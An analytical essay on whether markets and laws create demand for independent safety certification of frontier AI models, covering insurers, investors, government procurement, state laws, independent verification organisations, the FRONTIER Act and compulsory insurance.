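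Customers may resist broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said such an exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Other insurers see an opportunity to sell AI cover. In November 2026 Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses that use AI agents to act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*). The following month Coalition added clauses that confirm and extend its cover for AI (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Markets/Coverages*). Insurers can evidently offer some AI cover before there is a common certificate.

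According to Fortune (2025), AIUC sets a standard, arranges audits and sells insurance priced according to how safe the system is. Suppose an uncertified agent costs its insurer an average of $100,000 a year in claims and a certified one $60,000. The insurer can take up to $40,000 off the premium, so a certificate that costs $30,000 can pay for itself.

Existing security certificates may be a poor guide for insurers. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents, mostly from April 2025 to March 2026, and judged that standard cyber security measures would not have helped in 329 of them and would have helped only partly in the other 28. For example, a password check can confirm who is using an AI system, but not whether its legal citations are real. The sample includes only incidents that became public, and one person decided what would have helped. Kenneally also runs a company that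 aims to supply insurers with evidence on AI risks.

Kenneally thinks the new AI policies, which are usually narrow and have low limits, mostly suit frequent, limited losses. A smaller group of incidents involved deaths, foreign governments or failures that hit many policyholders at once, and insurers would find these losses hard to absorb.

A policy's limit also weakens the insurer's interest in preventing a disaster. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and its developer's policy pays at most $5 million. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $500. Testing that halves the risk would save society $500,000 a year and the insurer $250, far too little to pay for an audit. The same policy would cover the whole loss from a $1 million leak. Laws that require developers to carry more insurance could change this,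 if insurers were willing to provide it.

### Investors

Investors might want a developer certified because an accident would reduce the value of their shares. The organisations Reframe Venture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute surveyed 56 venture-capital investors between September 2025 and February 2026. Their main results, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues use as evidence of an unmet need, were:

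| Investors' answer | Share | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially | 73% | 41 |
| Their own firm has enough expertise on the subject | 27% | 15 |
| Their own firm is good at assessing AI risks | 14% | 8 |

Fewer than half of the investors include responsible AI in their checks before investing, according to UK Private Capital (2026). That is a better measure of demand than the 73 per cent, because the checks take time and can stop a deal. But it doesn't show how many investors would insist on a certificate from an outside body.

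*Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that over 90 per cent of the investors surveyed saw major investment opportunities in products such as assurance systems and tools for governing AI. This shows that they would like to own companies that sell certificates, but not that they would refuse to fund an AI developer without one. The survey's sponsors promote responsible investment in AI, and investors who already cared about it were probably more likely to answer. Even in a random sample of 56, the 73 per cent figure could be off by about 12 percentage points either way.

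Pension funds and other institutions that supply venture capital have a broader interest. Three in four of those consulted for a related project saw the harm that data and AI technology does to others as a significant long-term investment risk, according to ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*. A large pension fund may own part of an AI developer and also part of the banks and hospitals that an AI-assisted attack would hit, so it would bear some damage that the developer's customers would not. Such funds are therefore among the more plausible sources of demand for protecting outsiders. But only 19 per cent of respondents thought they had enough expertise to invest responsibly in this field.

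Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public shows another limit on investors' influence. A trust will elect most of the board, and a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). Public shareholders who want Anthropic certified can sell their shares or complain, but they can't outvote the founders.

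The filing may still give investors better information than a pledge would, because shareholders can sue under American securities law over false or misleading statements in it. That gives weight to Anthropic's admission in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. But a financial auditor's opinion covers the company's accounts, not the accuracy of its statements about the dangers of its models.

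### Governments as buyers

Governments can require an outside assessment from companies that sell to them without requiring one from companies that sell only to private customers. The American government has long done this for data security. FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services, uses independent assessors to check how suppliers protect federal data. An AI company that wants to sell its chatbot to agencies therefore has a strong reason to pass a security assessment, although passing doesn't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

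For AI itself, the government has relied more on its own testing. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, such as systems that help decide who gets benefits. This second-party assessment may protect the agency and the people it serves, but it gives the developer no certificate to show anyone else. The federal tests of frontier models that began in 2026 have a similar drawback because their rules are secret.

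Developers can also compete fiercely on price in this market. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. A certificate can't raise the price much when developers are nearly giving the product away to win customers, but it could still be a requirement for bidding, much as the Energy Star label was a requirement for selling in some markets.

### Cheap models and other people's risks

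Companies' choice of models suggests that certified safety is seldom their first concern. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026).

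The chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so they have a reason to emphasise how far the models have spread. Price is only one of the three attractions they list. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers keeps its data away from the developer, so it has less need for a certificate that the developer handles data safely. The chairs' proposed ban would be based on a model's country of origin, so a Chinese developer could not avoid it by passing a better audit.

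Cursor is also on KPMG's list of AIUC-1 holders. A company can evidently get its agent certified to reassure customers and still run it on an inexpensive model. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who favour certification, concede that many decisions still depend on price, convenience, speed or brand. They give no figures for how often this happens, and nobody has tested whether buyers choosing between two similar models would pay more for the certified one.

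Sellers' examples of losses nearly all involve a buyer or its customers. Fortune mentions leaked personal data and misquoted tax information, and ElevenLabs mentions an agent that gives a customer the wrong answer. A company can estimate what such mistakes cost and decide whether a certificate is worth the money. Protection for outsiders is harder to sell because buyers bear little of the damage. AIUC-1 does have sections on safety and society, but Zeltser warns that companies can meet some of the requirements in those sections with documents alone.

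The deepest outside examinations of frontier developers did not depend on customers. METR took no payment for its autumn work at Anthropic, and companies are now hiring auditors under the White House accord after pressure from the government. Customers may care more than this suggests. Some probably assume a regulator has already checked the model, and no certifier has yet offered them a frontier model certified for dangerous capabilities. A large bank could test its own interest by asking suppliers for two prices, with and without an independent repeat of the network break-in test.

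## Laws and proposals that would reward or require certification

Customers rarely pay for proof that a model is safe for other people, so governments that want it may have to create the demand. The mildest way is to punish companies for false claims about their safety work. Governments can also reward developers that volunteer for an outside check, or require one.

### Holding companies to their word

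The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, even if no law required the company to say anything. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and it matters to their decisions.

For example, a developer might promise on its website to run a network break-in test on every new model before release, then skip it for the latest one. If business customers relied on the promise, the FTC would have a case, and the developer's own records could prove that it skipped the test. A vaguer claim would be much harder to disprove. A company can also end a promise by openly changing it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause. Customers who sign up after such a change would have little basis to claim that the old version misled them.

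The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. This gives the FTC some leverage over companies that make precise promises but none over those that promise nothing, so strict enforcement on its own could lead developers to promise less.

Victims of an AI-assisted attack have probably never read the developer's promises, but they may be able to sue for negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in negligence suits, because American courts ask what a reasonable company would do, not just what most companies do.

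### Rewards for volunteering

Several states have considered giving certified developers an advantage in court. The certifiers would be independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes how this would work in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. The state sets safety goals, and each IVO sets technical criteria for meeting them. Developers that volunteer for assessment and pass get a seal of approval, which they lose if they stop meeting the criteria. An IVO that loses its independence from the industry loses its licence. Fathom hopes that states will recognise each other's standards, as they do with driving licences, so that a national scheme could develop without Congress.

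Connecticut has gone furthest, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. A law it enacted in spring 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates will help companies in court but won't block lawsuits completely. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have offered a shield from tort liability (the duty to pay for harm done to others) to developers that met the standards of an accredited private body. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

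The amount of protection a certificate gives strongly affects how a developer behaves after getting it. In a hypothetical case, a developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident causing $100 million of damage, and victims who sue win 40 per cent of the time. An extra precaution, which the certifier doesn't require, would cost $800,000 a year and halve the chance of an accident.

| What the certificate does in court | Developer's expected payout per year | What the precaution saves the developer |
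|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4 million | $2 million |
| Halves the victims' chance of winning | $2 million | $1 million |
| Blocks all claims | $0 | $0 |

The developer still has a financial reason to take the precaution under partial protection but not under full immunity, even though the precaution would prevent $5 million of expected damage a year.

*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a proposal by Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped develop the IVO idea, to shield developers from liability for harm that customers cause by misusing a model. Buyers have little reason to pay to protect strangers, so victims' lawsuits may be the main financial pressure on developers to prevent this harm, and the shield would remove that pressure.

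Supporters can reply that an IVO could add the missing precaution to its criteria within months, while a court might take years to decide that a developer should have taken it. Victims might also lose less than it seems by giving up the right to sue. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that under current law, developers are liable only if they failed to take a well-established precaution and the victim can prove it would have prevented the harm. But if such lawsuits are that hard to win, protection from them is a weak reason to get certified.

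The European Union offers a different reward to companies that sign a voluntary code of practice under its AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on companies that make general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. The code, published in July 2025, sets out in detail how to meet those duties. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply, while those that don't must show it another way and can expect more questions from the European Commission. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026.

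Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter commits companies to having qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code therefore creates some demand for outside testing, but it doesn't provide for a certificate. The law behind the code probably explains much of its appeal, since developers that refuse to sign still have to meet the same duties.

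### Published frameworks and compulsory audits

Three American states have turned parts of the voluntary pledges into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also forbids them from making materially false statements about whether they follow the framework, so the state doesn't need to show that a customer relied on the claim. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

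Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A New York State Senate bill, which went to committee, would have large developers engage a third party to verify that they follow their own frameworks.

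In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom complains that these state laws leave developers "grading their own homework". The audits in Illinois should partly address this, although a company that writes its own framework still decides how much an auditor can hold it to. Fathom wants something like a crash test, in which an outsider tests the product itself.

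### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed a more ambitious plan with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They call it regulatory markets, and it works as follows:

1. The government decides on the outcome it wants, such as a limit on the risk that a model will help with a major cyberattack.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods would achieve this.
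3. Every developer above a certain size has to buy oversight from one of them, but can choose which.
4. The private regulators write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete for business.
5. The government checks the results, and takes away the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

In Fathom's version, developers can decline to take part. In Hadfield's, they can choose their regulator but can't go without one.

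Competition is supposed to make regulation cheaper and better. One regulator might require forty tests costing $2 million, while another catches the same dangers with ten tests costing $500,000. The second would deserve to win clients, but it would also win them if its ten tests caught far fewer dangers and the government couldn't tell. The plan therefore depends on the government's ability to measure outcomes, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

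Regulators with good tests also need an incentive to keep using them. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model how a government could pay private regulators so that they stay vigilant. They recommend paying regulators every time, except when the government finds that a regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. They warn that paying a bounty for each unsafe developer caught is likely to fail, because developers learn how closely their regulator looks and adjust their behaviour to it. A careful regulator would then have well-behaved clients and earn no bounties.

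In a simplified example, careful oversight of one developer costs the regulator 10, and careless oversight costs nothing. Developers behave safely under a careful regulator but take risks under a careless one, who catches them one time in five. The government later discovers half of the cases the careless regulator missed.

| What the government pays | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns, on average |
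|---|---|---|
| 50 for each unsafe developer caught | −10 | 10 |
| 50 every time, unless it finds a missed danger | 40 | 30 |

The second method still depends on the government finding out about mistakes. In this example, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one if the government discovers fewer than a quarter of the missed cases. If the government pays 200 instead of 50, it needs to discover only one in sixteen, because a careless regulator has more to lose. Higher pay therefore helps with rare dangers, where most mistakes stay hidden for years, but it makes good oversight expensive.

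In the example, regulators also have a reason to relax if developers behave safely no matter who regulates them, because a careless regulator then earns 50 and a careful one 40. The government would therefore have to re-check some of the regulators' work even when nothing has gone wrong, much as engineers re-checked the auditors' work in Gujarat.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, combines a compulsory version of the IVO with an ordinary audit (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and classifies the larger ones by their revenue and spending over the previous three years.

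| | Annual audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Question for the assessor | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's other safeguards good enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
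| Licence for the assessor | Not required | From a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

The biggest developers would need both. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this division because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law and leaves the difficult judgements to specialists.

It is hard to judge whether a model's safeguards are acceptable. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), they are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Read literally, the standard would let a model with expected benefits of $50 billion pass despite a one in ten chance of a $100 billion disaster. Two honest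 IVOs could also estimate a model's benefits very differently.

The bill deals better with secrecy. An IVO would send its full report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress bad news. The developer could redact the public version to protect trade secrets or security, but federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad. Under such a rule, an official would have seen the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November report. The IVO would also have to describe any important limits on its access.

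An IVO could not stop a release itself. Within 14 days of a report, the developer would have to explain what it was doing about the recommended fixes, and the IVO would give its opinion a week later. The section on IVOs wouldn't require the developer to make the fixes, but the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is required. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the model for 45 days on preliminary evidence, or for 90 days at a time after a formal finding. Fines would go up to $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million a day for defying a suspension.

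Under the bill, the IVO signs a report on strengths and weaknesses instead of awarding a pass, and the developer gets no protection from lawsuits, so the report is not strictly a certificate. A bank could still read the public version before choosing a model, and would learn more from it than from a simple pass.

The requirement to hire an IVO could take about two years to apply. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence six months later, the biggest developers would have until about the end of February 2029 to hire an IVO. By then they would probably have released several more generations of models.

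HB9925 may not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), last updated in September, shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress and reported that the president remained opposed to regulation.

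OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Its support carries some weight because the bill would make outside checks compulsory. But the bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The sponsors aim this clause at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, so a developer could support the bill partly to avoid differing state rules.

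Three other representatives take the opposite view of state law. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announces their SAFE AI Act, which would also require safety frameworks and outside checks but would let states adopt stronger rules. As of 19 November, the sponsors had published only an outline and were still asking for advice on the text.

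### Licensing, assignment and pooled fees

Under most of these plans, developers choose and pay the organisation that checks them. LawAI considers this the central flaw of IVOs, because a strict one can lose clients. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer and its annual auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. A developer could obey both rules and still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

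The bill holds IVOs to account mainly through the threat of losing their licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. This is close to what Bova and colleagues recommend, since an IVO keeps its income unless the government finds that it missed something. However, an IVO worried about its licence would also have a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the important ones harder to notice.

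The Under Secretary might hesitate to use revocation if only three organisations can do the work, because losing one could leave a large developer without an assessor for months. The bill partly provides for this by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are. An official could also bar an IVO from taking new clients while it finished its current work, which would penalise the IVO without leaving any developer without an assessor.

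The bill weakens another incentive by giving licensed IVOs almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The best argument for this clause is that small auditors might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest models. A cap on damages could address this concern while keeping IVOs financially liable.

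A public body could instead assign an assessor to each developer. Developers could then no longer reward lenient assessors, and random assignment was one of the reforms that together made auditors in Gujarat more truthful. The main objection is that assessors of frontier AI are not interchangeable, whereas Gujarat's audit firms roughly were. The public body could allow for this by choosing at random among assessors qualified for the job and making each assignment last several years. A developer could object to an assessor for a conflict of interest, but not for strictness.

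Under a pooled-fee system, every developer would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the fund would pay the assessors. Duflo and colleagues doubted that central payment would do much on its own, so the fund would probably need to be combined with random assignment and surprise re-checks, as in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act already has developers pay fees to cover the cost of registering them, so Congress could extend that mechanism.

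### An industry body like FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body led by the United States and similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, a private organisation funded by its members' fees. It writes rules, inspects brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

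One advantage of having a single examiner is that members can't shop around for a lenient one. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark argues that such a body could also keep careful developers from losing customers to competitors that rush ahead, since everyone would have to meet the same requirements before release. It could pay market salaries, which government agencies generally can't, and borrow safety staff from the developers to help write its rules.

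The obvious danger is that the industry would control its own regulator. Mark would give every member a seat on the board and add independent directors, subject to the supervising agency's approval. Mark also points out that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and thinks that a formal process would at least be public. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that companies would have less influence under a formal process.

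Frontier AI also has far fewer companies than finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one with little loss of income. A body with six members would lose perhaps a sixth of its budget, along with the staff that member had lent it. Fees required by law would reduce this problem. Expelling a broker works because the law then keeps it out of the business. Without a similar law for AI, an expelled developer could keep operating.

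Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. The body Hassabis proposes would need such tools as much as any IVO would.

### Compulsory insurance and the price of catastrophe

LawAI would rather require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer has its own money at stake, so a lenient assessment could cost it more than losing the client. It would either inspect the developer itself or hire an inspector it trusted. The early history of Underwriters Laboratories is encouraging, though fire insurers saw the effects of a bad inspection within a few years.

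In another essay, LawAI explains why an insurer may care more about safety than its customers do. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for that. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every house that doesn't catch fire. An insurer of several AI developers, or of the hospitals and banks that an AI-assisted attack would hit, might similarly gain from precautions that no single customer would pay for.

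Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes giving developers the same interest by making each bear part of the cost of a competitor's disaster. They would then have reason to watch one another, share safety research and perhaps insure each other, as many large American law firms do. American nuclear operators already have a somewhat similar arrangement. They buy private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more than it covers, all of them have to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. An AI developer might object to paying for a competitor it can't control, but that concern would also give it a reason to insist on inspections.

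Insurers may not be ready for this role. Some already exclude AI from their policies, and one insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box", according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how customers control those models, or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers had learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it, and they had never developed the means to verify their customers' security properly.

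A law could help with this problem by requiring developers to open their records to insurers, but insurers would still lack a history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. They cover some dangers without much history by estimating the risk from models and charging extra for their uncertainty. A high premium might be useful, because a developer could lower it by providing better evidence of safety.

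Very large losses are the harder problem, because an insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which set money aside in advance. Investors put money into a separate legal entity that holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a regular return, much like an insurance premium, and they lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe happens. Regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover to get a licence.

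Investors in a $1 billion bond who saw a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year would expect to lose $20 million a year, and would want at least that much on top of ordinary interest. If an audit convinced them that the chance was only 1 per cent, the developer could save about $10 million a year, enough to pay for a thorough audit. The bond would still cover only the first $1 billion of damage, and no payment could compensate for the worst outcomes that AI researchers worry about. Compulsory cover can therefore give developers a reason to reduce risks when somebody could pay for the damage, but larger risks would still need direct limits on what developers may build or release.

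Investors in a catastrophe bond would also need an estimate of the risk. Few of them could examine a frontier model, so they would probably rely on a specialist's report. If the developer that issued the bond chose and paid the specialist, the specialist would have much the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies had before 2008.
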